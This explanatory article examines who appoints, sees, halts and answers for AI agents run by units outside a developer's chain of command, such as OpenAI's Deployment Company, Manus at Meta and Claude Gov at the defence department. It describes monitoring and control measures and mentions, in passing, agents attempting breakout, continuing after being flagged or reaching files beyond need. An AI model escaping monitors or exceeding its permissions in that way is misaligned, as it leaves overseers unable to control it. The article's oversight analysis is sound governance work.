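# Oversight of AI agents run by units outside an AI developer's normal chain of command

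## What counts as a separate unit

A separate unit is a team or company that runs an artificial intelligence (AI) developer's agents but whose head answers, on at least some matters, to someone outside the developer's main structure. It may be a subsidiary, a joint venture, a company the developer has bought, a team with government security clearance, or an outside organisation that tests models for the developer. The developer is the company that trains the model on which an agent runs, and an agent is an AI system that acts with little human direction at each step. The main structure is the developer's ordinary chain of command, in which research, security and safety staff answer to the chief executive and the board. These staff ordinarily oversee the agents, which means watching, restricting and, where necessary, halting them.

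### Agents and the staff who watch them

Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent works in a loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisational boundaries, describes the loop's steps: the agent gathers context, takes an action, observes the outcome and starts again. In the framework's terms, the harness is the software that keeps the loop going and runs the agent's tools. The action space is everything the agent can reach, meaning its tools, its permissions and the systems it can contact. Whoever sets up the harness and grants the permissions decides much of what an agent can do, and that need not be the developer.

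An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, accounts or other software, with little human direction at each step. The independence needed to count as an agent is a matter of degree. In practice, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, required a system to be able to write to a computer and choose its own tools. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, agents can work on their own for hours, write and debug code, manage email and calendars, and shop. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and tests, notes that most agents are not fully autonomous, so a person still approves, corrects or interrupts them.

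AI developers are among the heaviest users of their own agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at any one time in August 2026. It also reports that by November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. Anthropic found that its staff intervened an average of 3.3 times per session with Claude Code, its programming agent, in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August.

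Research staff build the models and run many of the agents. Security staff control which machines, accounts and networks an agent can reach, and safety staff test how the models behave and monitor them for problems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what a developer must decide when it uses its models in-house: who gets access, which uses it forbids (such as unsupervised access to customer data), which behaviours it monitors, how employees report incidents, and how often it reviews all of this.

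Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the security team cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to model weights and customer data, and set the computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. Software reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. In test environments, a classifier (a program that sorts an agent's actions into acceptable and suspect) looks for attempts to break out. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

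Humans do only a small part of this oversight. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, and that staff read about 50 of them. But people make the largest decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. The decision-makers are chief executives, chief scientists, safety and security committees, and, at Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's safety policy.

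### Solid and dotted lines

A reporting line is the relationship in which a manager directs and appraises another person and can overrule them. The manager usually also controls the budget and writes the performance review. Organisation charts show this relationship as a solid line. A dotted line marks a secondary relationship, which is for sharing information or advice but not for giving orders.

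On a hypothetical AI developer's organization chart, the chief executive reports to the board. Solid lines show that the heads of research, security and safety and the chief operating officer report to the chief executive. An engineer who runs coding agents reports to the head of research. A dotted line connects the engineer to the head of security, who may ask for logs and suggest tighter permissions. If the engineer declines, the head of security can take the matter to the head of research and, if that fails, to the chief executive, who can settle it with an order.

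The developer might also have a subsidiary with its own chief executive and board, on which the developer holds some seats and outside investors hold the rest. One of the subsidiary's engineers runs the same agents on the same model, and the developer's head of security again has only an advisory role. If the engineer declines the advice, nobody in the developer's chain of command can order the engineer to follow it. The developer has to act through its board seats or a contract, or cut off the subsidiary's access to the model.

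Anthropic says it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month in April 2026. Around the same time, it began moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. A chief executive can order that kind of reassignment only for people whose reporting lines lead to the chief executive.

### Four questions

An organization chart shows the lines of command but not the AI agents, so four questions are used to decide whether a unit is separate: who appoints and pays the unit's head, who can see what its agents do, who can stop those agents, and who must answer for them. The unit is separate on any question where the answer is someone outside the main structure.

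Appointment and pay come first because a manager has most reason to follow the person who can dismiss her and set her bonus. Legal ownership only partly determines who that person is. A majority owner can usually choose most of a subsidiary's directors, who choose its head, but the head then takes instructions from the subsidiary's board. Within a single company, the person who appoints and pays a unit's head may be an executive outside the normal chain of command who also has other duties. For example, VentureBeat (2025) reported that the chief executive of Manus, an agent maker that Meta agreed to buy in 2025, was expected to report to Meta's chief operating officer. Such an executive and the head of security are both under the chief executive, who is the first person with the authority to settle a disagreement between them.

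Sight means access to the agents' transcripts, the commands they issue and the traffic they send. It can be split between two parties. A developer that hosts the model may see every request the agent makes to it, while only the unit sees what the agent then does to the files on the unit's own network. Sight can also have gaps within the main structure. OpenAI reports monitoring its models in "most" settings, not all, as Pistillo and colleagues point out. The gaps can be larger outside the main structure. Anthropic wrote that in its own security drive it had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

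Seeing an agent misbehave does not stop it. In a case disclosed by OpenAI and retold by Pistillo and colleagues, the monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the flag three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours. Stop authority is the right and the technical ability to halt an agent without the consent of the unit that runs it. A developer may have only one of these. For example, a contract can give it the right to halt agents on machines it cannot reach. Conversely, a developer that serves the model over the internet can always switch off access, but doing so also halts the unit's legitimate work.

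The last question is who is responsible after an agent causes harm. If an agent deletes a client's records, someone has to explain what happened, fix it and pay for the damage. Contracts and statutes may assign that duty to the unit, the developer or the client, even if that party could not see or stop the agent.

The four answers often differ. OpenAI (2026) describes the OpenAI Deployment Company, which builds AI systems inside client firms, as a "standalone business unit" and also as "an extension of OpenAI", majority-owned and controlled by it. Its ownership suggests that it is part of OpenAI, but its day-to-day management suggests that it is separate. The launch announcement does not identify who can halt an agent at a client's site, which is normal for such an announcement and does not mean that nobody can. In a security-cleared team, by contrast, the team's head can be a regular employee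 who reports directly to the head of research, while secrecy rules keep the head of research from reading what the team's agents do.

### The kinds

| Kind | What it is | Where an outside answer usually lies |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary | A company that the developer owns wholly or by majority | Its own board and chief executive |
| Joint venture | A company that the developer sets up and funds with partners | A board that the partners share |
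| Acquired company | A firm that the developer bought and left running | The executive who took it over, or its old management |
| Group under a different executive | A team inside the company but off the research, security and safety lines | A chief operating officer or head of sales, for example |
| Security-cleared team | Staff whom a government has vetted to handle secrets | The government client, which decides who may see the work |
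| Contracted tester | An outside organisation that runs the developer's models to test them | Its own management |

The kinds of unit overlap, and OpenAI's Deployment Company fits two of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DeployCo subsidiary adopts Palantir's playbook* calls it a subsidiary, while Cooley's *OpenAI Forms New Joint Venture, OpenAI Deployment Company, and Acquires Tomoro* (2026), a notice from the law firm that advised OpenAI on the deal, calls it a joint venture. Units can also contain other units. By July 2026 the Deployment Company had made two acquisitions of its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). Each purchase can add another manager between an agent and the developer's security staff, unless the buyer folds the new firm into its existing teams.

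### Customers, remote offices and safety teams

Under the four questions alone, every customer would count as a separate unit, because every customer has a head whom the developer does not appoint. The condition that a separate unit runs *the developer's* agents excludes them. To meet it, a unit must work on the developer's behalf or have access that the developer does not sell to ordinary buyers.

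Anthropic makes nearly this distinction in its rules for outside partners. The rules cover organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking, and exempt customers who use safeguarded models such as Claude Fable 5. The Decoder reports a similar contrast at OpenAI. ChatGPT Enterprise customers buy licensed seats, whereas the Deployment Company's engineers build custom systems inside the client and should see upcoming models early. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies three differences between a developer's in-house use of a model and its public release: the model's configuration, its privileges and the stakes of the work. Unlike an ordinary customer, a separate unit can have an insider's configuration and privileges even though its head is outside the developer's normal chain of command.

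Whether a unit counts as separate depends on who directs it and what controls its agents run under, more than on its location or legal status. An office on another continent is part of the main structure if its manager reports to the head of research and its agents run under the same monitors and permissions as everyone else's. This is true even if the office is legally a subsidiary, as many are for reasons of tax or employment law. A group down the corridor from the chief executive can be more separate than the foreign office if it takes its orders from a client.

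An internal safety team differs from a separate unit because it supervises agents that others run and reports within the developer's normal chain of command. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) proposed in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that developers create such a team to oversee in-house use of their models, with a higher board making the final decisions. In one version, the board would consist of independent experts outside the chain of command. The board would still not be a separate unit, because it would oversee agents without running any.

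Outside assessors are organisations independent of the developer that examine its models, safeguards or management. Most of them also don't count as separate units. For example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger of Anthropic's models acting against the company's intentions. An internal team and METR, an independent evaluation organisation, reviewed the report, but reviewing it didn't involve running any agents. An assessor becomes a contracted tester, and so a separate unit, once it runs the developer's models as agents on its own systems.

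### Two borderline cases

Suppose a bank licenses a model, and the developer lends the bank ten engineers for six months. The engineers stay on the developer's payroll but take daily instructions from the bank's head of technology. The bank is a customer, since it bought access on terms any other bank could get. The bank grants the agents their permissions, keeps the logs, can switch the agents off, and answers to its own regulator.

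The engineers are harder to classify, and their status depends on what they bring with them. If they use only the bank's licence, they are consultants helping a customer build its own agents. If they bring unreleased models, weaker safeguards or accounts on the developer's systems, they are running the developer's agents under another company's direction, and the ten of them count as a separate unit, though the bank still does not.

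In the second case, twelve researchers leave the research division and report directly to the chief executive, who wants a new kind of agent quickly. The team has skipped a layer of management but is still in the main structure, because the chief executive heads that structure. As long as security staff still log the team's agents and can halt them, the only change is a shorter reporting line.

If the chief executive went further and exempted the team from monitoring, oversight would be worse than in many subsidiaries. The team would still not be a separate unit, because the chief executive also commands the security staff and could withdraw the exemption at any time. It would become one if the chief executive handed it to the head of sales or let an outside client decide who may see the logs. Whether a unit is separate therefore depends on who holds authority over the agents. This has little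 bearing on how well they are monitored, since a separate unit can still send every log to the developer.

### Why companies create them

Speed is the reason developers give most openly for keeping a unit separate. OpenAI said it made the Deployment Company a standalone unit so that the new company could develop the "operating model, pace, and customer focus" the work needs. A company with its own shares can also raise money from investors who want a stake in one line of business, and the Deployment Company started with more than $4 billion. An acquired firm may already have a product and paying users, which gives the buyer a reason to leave it running. Manus, for example, was to keep selling its subscriptions from Singapore.

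Secrecy rules often leave a developer little choice about setting up a separate unit. A government that lets a company handle classified material decides which employees may see it, and the company has to build a team around those people. Testers, however, are kept separate on purpose. Pistillo and colleagues want independent third parties or government assessors to examine developers' reports about their own agents, to ensure the reports are accurate and complete. An examiner whom the developer can overrule is poorly placed to do that.

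## Subsidiaries, joint ventures and acquired companies

A developer that founds, joins or buys another company gets some mix of ownership, legal control and day-to-day direction. Ownership is a claim on the company's profits and sale price. Legal control is the power to choose the directors, which depends on the votes that shares carry. Day-to-day direction is the power to tell staff what to build, which tools to use and what permissions to give an agent.

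A founder who owns all the shares and runs the office has all of these powers, but larger companies divide them. Suppose a company issues 100 shares, of which 30 carry ten votes each and 70 carry one. Whoever holds those 30 shares has 300 of the 370 votes and picks the board, although 70% of the profits go to other people. The chief executive the board hires may then run the company for months without instructions from any shareholder.

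When an agent misbehaves, the person directing the work can usually act first. Shareholders with enough votes can replace a chief executive who ignores safety advice, but that takes days or weeks, while an agent can wipe a database in seconds. Legal control has more effect before an incident, when a controlling owner can make the unit adopt the owner's monitoring rules, and afterward, when it can order changes.

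### The OpenAI Deployment Company

OpenAI launched the Deployment Company on 11 May 2026 to place "forward-deployed engineers" inside client organisations, where they build software around the client's existing systems. The Decoder traces the practice to Palantir, a data-analysis firm that began sending engineers to intelligence agencies in the mid-2000s because its platform was nearly unusable without heavy customisation. According to OpenAI, a typical engagement starts with identifying where AI could be most valuable to the client. The engineers and the client's managers then choose a few workflows, and the engineers build, test and launch systems that connect OpenAI's models to the client's data, tools and controls.

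OpenAI's own engineers had already done this kind of work at BBVA, a Spanish bank that is also one of the Deployment Company's founding partners. *全力推动企业部署AI！*, a Chinese-language article by Zhao Ying (赵颖) that relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes a credit-risk analysis tool that the bank's staff had worked on for months. An OpenAI engineer suggested adding agents to check the other agents' output, and the tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. The added agents checked the quality of the analysis, so a client with this kind of check may still lack one for agents that exceed their permissions.

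Nineteen investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators joined OpenAI in the venture. The private equity firm TPG leads the group, and the consultancies McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain & Company are among the investors. Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) put the venture's value at $10 billion before the investors added $4 billion. If every share carried an equal claim, $4 billion would buy 4/14 of the venture, or about 29%, leaving OpenAI with a large majority.

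OpenAI did not buy that majority mainly with cash. Shortly before the launch, Quartz (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI would put in $500 million at first, could add $1 billion later, and would keep super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary ones. OpenAI doesn't need the extra votes while it owns most of the shares, but they would let it keep choosing the board if the company issued new shares to pay for acquisitions and OpenAI's stake fell below half.

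Ownership and legal control therefore both rest with OpenAI. The Deployment Company's own managers direct its daily work, though some have close ties to OpenAI. Zhao reports that the Deployment Company's chief technology officer, Arnaud Fournier, spent four years leading a team of more than 100 forward-deployed engineers at OpenAI, and that OpenAI planned to lend the company some of its remaining team. A lent engineer would know whom to call at OpenAI about a misbehaving agent, but whether OpenAI's managers could still give that engineer orders depends on the terms of the loan.

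Most of the other engineers come from firms that were never part of OpenAI's main structure. The purchase of Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm, was to bring about 150 engineers and deployment specialists, and Axios reported that buying Northslope, another AI firm, would bring the number of engineers into the hundreds. Tomoro had built AI systems for Tesco and Virgin Atlantic, so its staff would arrive with their own habits for testing software and granting permissions. The Deployment Company can replace those habits with OpenAI's, but someone has to decide to do so and train several hundred people.

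### What a guaranteed return would encourage

Axios reported that the investors get a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5% and that their profits are capped, and noted that OpenAI had left this out of its announcement. Quartz reported that OpenAI had committed to paying the return annually over five years. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* describes the arrangement as a trade in which OpenAI keeps strategic control and the financial investors get something close to an income. Private equity funds do not typically receive a guaranteed return from the company that runs the business.

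If the investors paid in all $4 billion at the start, a 17.5% return would be $700 million a year. If the returns compounded instead of being paid out annually, the investors would be owed about $9 billion after five years, including their original $4 billion. The Next Web reports that they are paying the money in over the five years, which would make both sums smaller.

These terms would change who pays when someone halts an agent. Suppose OpenAI's security staff want to stop the agents at ten clients for a month, which would cost the Deployment Company $50 million in profit. With ordinary shares, investors who own 29% would bear about $14 million of the loss. With a guaranteed return, and profits already below the guaranteed level, OpenAI would have to cover the full $50 million. OpenAI would also lose what those clients pay to use its models, which The Decoder points out is separate from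 consulting income.

Outside investors would therefore have less reason than ordinary shareholders to resist a halt, while OpenAI would have more. The cap further reduces investors' reason to resist, because those who have reached it gain nothing from faster growth. But OpenAI also has a reason to accept a halt, since its name is on the model and the company, and it has the most to lose if an agent causes serious damage at a client. Which of OpenAI's two incentives is stronger probably depends on the size of the risk, because a halt to prevent a remote danger is easier to put off than one after an agent has already deleted something.

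The Deployment Company's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, which OpenAI presents as an advantage in finding clients. A private equity firm could therefore own part of the Deployment Company and most of a client where the company's agents work. If an agent lost the client's records, the firm would share the client's loss even though its return from the Deployment Company was safe. The firm therefore has a reason to demand careful work as well as a reason to press its businesses to sign up.

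These points are inferred from reported financial terms and do not describe any decision that OpenAI or the Deployment Company has made. The pay of the unit's managers may matter more from day to day, because a manager whose bonus depends on the number of systems launched has a reason to launch quickly, whatever investors were promised. OpenAI's announcement gives no details of pay.

### Whose rules the agents run under

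OpenAI did not say in its announcement whose safety rules apply to the agents that the Deployment Company builds, who monitors them, or who investigates when one goes wrong. It said that its models would connect to the client's own controls and that the Deployment Company would stay close to OpenAI's research, product and in-house deployment teams, but it did not say whether OpenAI's security staff read the agents' logs. OpenAI may well have settled these matters in internal policies or contracts with clients.

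When OpenAI hosts the model itself, it keeps some influence regardless of the contract terms, because it can refuse the agents' requests. Engineers in the field also report what fails, and The Decoder expects OpenAI to use these reports in designing its next models and products, so news of failures would travel from the unit to the main structure. But a product team that wants to know why an agent gave up on an invoice may not notice, or pass on, that the agent also opened a folder it had no reason to open.

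OpenAI announced at re:Invent, a conference held by Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), that engineers from AWS, OpenAI and the Deployment Company would work together inside clients' own AWS environments. Including the client, one project could involve staff from four employers. An AWS engineer might give an agent access to a database, a Deployment Company engineer might write the instructions that lead it to copy the wrong table, and the client's staff might be the first to see the copy. Each of them could report to a different manager, and each employer might have only part of the record of what happened.

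### Anthropic's services company

On 4 May 2026, a week before OpenAI's launch, Anthropic announced a similar company with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) describes the new company's intended customers as mid-sized organisations that lack the staff to build AI systems themselves, such as community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems. In one example, the company's engineers would work with clinicians and IT staff at a network of medical practices to build tools for documentation, medical coding and requests for insurers' approval.

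The two ventures differ most in ownership. OpenAI stated that it owns a majority of its venture and controls it. Anthropic named itself as one of four founders and listed five further backers, but did not publish anyone's share, the division of votes or the name of a chief executive. Anthropic might hold a majority, a small stake with special voting rights, or neither. Chowdhry (2026), in *Anthropic Partners With Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman, And Goldman*, gives the venture's size as $1.5 billion, but that figure does not show who controls it. According to Axios, Goldman Sachs is the only investor in both companies.

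The two companies also differ in staffing. The Deployment Company is buying whole firms of engineers and borrowing some people from OpenAI. Anthropic plans for engineers from its Applied AI group to work on projects with the new company's own engineering team. The joint press release, Anthropic (2026), calls the company a "standalone entity" with Anthropic's engineering resources "embedded directly within its team", whereas Anthropic's own announcement describes its engineers as working "alongside" that team.

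The two phrases could describe the same arrangement, but they suggest different reporting lines. An engineer who works alongside a team normally keeps her manager at Anthropic, who can order her to stop an agent. An engineer embedded in the team may take daily instructions from the new company's managers and hear from Anthropic mainly at her annual review. In either case, someone Anthropic pays would be close to the agents, which is not true at most of a developer's customers. If she had access to an agent's logs, she might notice odd behavior before any automated monitor detected it.

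The companies' access to models is harder to compare. The Deployment Company's engineers should get early access to upcoming OpenAI models. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's venture would work directly with Anthropic's research and product staff, but that does not necessarily give it access to unreleased models. The venture will also join Accenture, Deloitte and PwC in the Claude Partner Network, a programme for firms that help customers use Claude. If it receives only what those three firms receive, it is closer to an ordinary partner, and the case for treating it as a separate unit depends on Anthropic having founded it and supplying some of its engineers.

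Anthropic's announcement, like OpenAI's, does not specify whose safety rules or monitoring apply to the agents. This omission could matter more here because the intended customers have small technical staffs. A network of medical practices may have only a few IT staff and would depend on the new company or Anthropic to notice a problem, whereas a large bank has a security department that can read an agent's logs and revoke its permissions at night.

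### Manus at Meta

Manus, a Singapore-based company, makes a general-purpose agent that does market research, writes code and analyses data. Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying the company. Meta said it planned to offer the agents "across our consumer and business products, including in Meta AI", its assistant (Fortune, 2025). Press reports put the price between $2 billion and $3 billion.

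Meta's reporting lines separated Manus from the people who build Meta's models. The Decoder's *Meta pays $3 billion for Manus AI* (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Manus' chief executive, Xiao Hong, would become a vice president and report to Meta's chief operating officer, Javier Olivan. Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Alexandr Wang, was responsible for model development. The Decoder took the arrangement as a sign that Meta regarded Manus as a product rather than a research project. Companies commonly put an acquired firm under an operations executive for that reason, and the arrangement does not imply that Meta's security staff had no say over the agent.

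Manus does not neatly fit the definition of a separate unit, because Meta had not trained the model behind the agent. When Manus launched in March 2025, it ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and several open-source tools, and when Meta bought it, The Decoder still described it as built on competitors' models. For an agent running on Claude, Anthropic was the developer, Manus was the customer that built the harness, and Meta was the customer's new owner. Control was split between Anthropic, which could cut off the model but had no say in who ran Manus, and Meta, which could replace the managers but not change the model.

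Accounts of the deal also differed on who would make decisions. The law firm Davis Polk's *Meta Platforms acquisition of Manus AI* summarised the plan as Meta operating and selling the Manus service and integrating it into its own products. Xiao, quoted in eWeek's *Meta Makes $2 Billion Bet on AI Agents With Manus Acquisition*, promised that the deal would not change "how Manus works or how decisions are made". Both could be true for a while, because a new owner can take over legal control, contracts and revenue on the first day and still leave the managers to run the product day to day as before.

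The arrangement lasted about four months before the Chinese government intervened. Manus' founders had started the business in China and moved to Singapore in 2025. Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* reports that China's National Development and Reform Commission announced on 27 April 2026 that a foreign-investment security review had prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* gives the same account of the order.

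Meta cut its internal connections to Manus about five weeks later. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Meta had barred Manus and its staff from its internal data systems since the start of June (carried by The Straits Times as *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data*). Meta's employees could no longer use Manus for internal projects. They were told in an internal memo to move existing projects to Meta's own systems and to start nothing new on Manus.

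After the cut, Manus kept adding features, including data from the web-analytics firm Similarweb and functions from Shopify, which makes software for online shops. Its users could still connect it to Gmail, the code-hosting service GitHub, Instagram and Ads Manager, the tool businesses use to buy and manage advertising on Meta's services. So in June 2026, Meta had shut Manus out of its internal data, but advertisers could still link the agent to one of Meta's most important products. These two facts may be consistent, because an advertiser who links the agent to her account gives it access to her own campaigns, not to Meta's internal records. But an agent that its owner blocks in one place can keep working in another, so someone has to decide on each connection separately.

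The separation took the rest of the summer. In June, the Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reported that early investors including HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent were taking part in a $2 billion buyback, and that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026), dated 11 August, told customers that the company would delete data that certain users had generated since 29 December 2025, the day Meta announced the purchase. The deletion was scheduled for 23 and 24 August, and affected users could back up their data first.

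If the deleted data included records of what the agents had done, anyone investigating an incident from those months would have to rely on copies that users had kept. Manus attributed the deletion to regulatory requirements in certain jurisdictions, so a legal duty to separate two companies may conflict with the need to keep logs.

Manus announced on 1 September that it was independent again and that its founders would continue to lead it. By 8 October its parent company, Butterfly Effect, had raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026).

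Within about eight months, the Manus agent gained a new owner, lost its connection to that owner's internal systems and became independent again, all while customers were using it. A security engineer at Meta who kept a note of whom to call about a misbehaving Manus agent would have had to revise it after the purchase, in June and again in September. The reports of the separation describe no failure of oversight at either company, and the order to undo the deal came from a review of foreign investment. Acquisitions usually change more slowly, and few end in a government order, but any sale, merger or reorganisation can change who may halt an agent while the agent keeps running.

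### Meta's internal agent programme

A company can also put its agents under a different executive without buying or founding another company. In April 2026 Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, sent staff a memo about a plan called the Agent Transformation Accelerator. The Straits Times' *Meta head of product for ‘AI for work’ transformation leaving company*, a Reuters report from June, describes the plan as part of a restructuring to develop agents that could do work Meta's employees were doing. The restructuring also involved laying off 10% of the workforce and moving nearly as many people to new units.

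Emily Dalton Smith, formerly head of product for Meta's Threads app, led the part of the programme that included Metamate, Meta's main internal AI assistant. She told employees in May that executives wanted to bring Meta's scattered internal tools together in Metamate. Her team planned to let it search work files, coordinate coding from a chat and remember a person's work over time. Such an assistant would have wide permissions inside the company, since it would need to read many people's files and might also change code.

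The team was also planning to add dashboards and small websites like those Manus produced. Dalton Smith expected the new features to be available from 1 June, around the time that Meta shut Manus out of its internal systems. Reuters called the Manus-like features especially sensitive for that reason, but did not report that the programme had used Manus improperly or was unaware of the cut. A team can copy a product's features without any connection to that product. Even so, in May, after China had already ordered Meta to undo the purchase, a product team under the chief technology officer was making plans around an agent whose chief executive reportedly answered to the chief operating officer.

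On 17 June, about two months after Meta told employees that she would lead this work, Dalton Smith announced that she was leaving. She would stay for a time to help Bosworth with the transition. After that, someone else would have to be accountable for every agent her team ran, as happens whenever a manager leaves.

Whether the programme is a separate unit depends on whom Meta's security and safety staff answer to, which the Reuters report does not cover. If they answer to Bosworth, the programme is inside the main structure, because he can settle a dispute between them and the programme himself. If they answer to another executive, the dispute may have to go to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. The group that trained the model may be another party, since the programme's agents might run on models from Meta Superintelligence Labs, other companies or both.

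### The four questions for each case

Companies readily announce who owns a unit, and reporters often learn who its head reports to. Press releases seldom cover who can access an agent's logs or halt it, so most of the unknowns in the table concern those two points. "Unknown" means that none of the facts above answers the question, and "probably" marks an inference. The Manus row covers the period from the purchase to the start of June 2026.

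| Case | Who appoints and pays the head? | Who can see what the agents do? | Who can stop them? | Who must answer for them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deployment Company | Probably its board, which OpenAI controls | The client, on its own systems; probably OpenAI, for requests to models it hosts; who monitors is unknown | The client, by removing permissions; OpenAI, by cutting off models it hosts; who has the contractual right is unknown | Unknown; probably depends on the client's contract |
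| Anthropic's services company | Unknown | Probably the client and the engineers on the project; who monitors is unknown | The client, by removing permissions; probably Anthropic, by cutting off Claude; who has the contractual right is unknown | Unknown; probably depends on the client's contract |
| Manus at Meta | Meta, reportedly through its chief operating officer | Probably Manus; what Meta's security staff could see is unknown | Probably Manus' managers and Meta as owner; the model's supplier, by cutting off access | Probably Meta, as owner and seller of the service; how it divided the duty with Manus is unknown |
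| Agent Transformation Accelerator | Probably Meta's chief technology officer | Unknown | Probably the chief technology officer and the chief executive; whether security staff can act alone is unknown | Meta as a company; the responsible manager after Dalton Smith's departure is unknown |

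## Classified and government work behind information barriers

An information barrier is a legal or technical rule that stops one unit from seeing another's data or work. Meta created one when it shut Manus out of its internal data, and could have removed it. In classified work, the law imposes the barrier, which can separate an engineer from her own manager.

A person can read a classified file in the United States only if she has a security clearance, which the government grants after a background check, and a "need to know", meaning that her job requires that file. A developer's head of safety may have neither, and even a chief executive with a high clearance may have no need to know what a dozen of the company's engineers are doing for an intelligence agency.

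The reporting line still exists, but the manager has to appraise work he can't read. He learns that an agent has misbehaved only if someone authorized to tell him does.

### How Claude reached the defence department

The most detailed public account of such a deployment comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the US Department of War, as the government has called the Department of Defense since September 2025. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out facts that neither side disputed. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting. Since March 2025, the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

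Anthropic trains the model and hands it to the department or to one of its main contractors. Cloud providers and the department then test the model's security and behaviour, using prompts that mimic real work and comparing its answers with those of people and with a baseline. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, though it responds to the department's feedback. Once the model is in use, Anthropic cannot view the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model does not change on its own, so fixing a fault requires training a replacement, which goes through the tests again.

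Few of the developer's usual checks work after delivery. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that records risk scores for prompts but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic's usage policy still applies, but only as a contract term, and the company has no technical means of enforcing it.

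Anthropic's remaining oversight consists of the work it finishes before delivery and whatever the department chooses to report. Reports can work well. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial Claude model it was using refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. On a classified network, someone would first have to decide how much Anthropic may learn about a refused prompt.

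The department may watch its own systems closely, but the undisputed facts do not include who reads the risk scores, how often they are read, or which agents the department runs on Claude.

### The dispute over control of Claude

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare, which it thought Claude could not do reliably, and on mass surveillance of Americans, which it thought existing law did not adequately address. On 3 March 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic had already said it would challenge any such designation in court.

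The department treated the power to halt a model as a danger, though a safety team would count it as a safeguard. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also accused the company of wanting an approval role in operations. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would need to call them in real time for an exception to one of the company's two bans.

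Anthropic told a federal appeals court in an April filing that it had no visibility into deployed models and no "kill switch" for them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The courts then split over the two designations. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* summarises the ruling as finding that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain the department's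 operations even if the company had no access afterwards. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer add that the judges also gave weight to updates that Anthropic could in theory supply. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not require a malicious motive under the second statute, but the dissenting judge did.

The two decisions are easier to reconcile in terms of oversight than they look. Anthropic shapes a model's behaviour by training it and delivering replacement models, but has no direct control over the copy in use.

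In his memo, Michael counted it against Anthropic that its leadership had questioned Claude's use in an operation. He later explained that an executive had made a comment to a software vendor. The California court noted that the record did not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability or the operation's morality, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department before the designation that the company did not object. According to Steptoe's summary, the appeals court relied partly on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms, which may be the same episode. A developer that can't see how a client uses its model has to ask, and its staff have a reason to ask fewer questions if their questions can later count as evidence of unreliability, though nothing in the case shows that this has happened.

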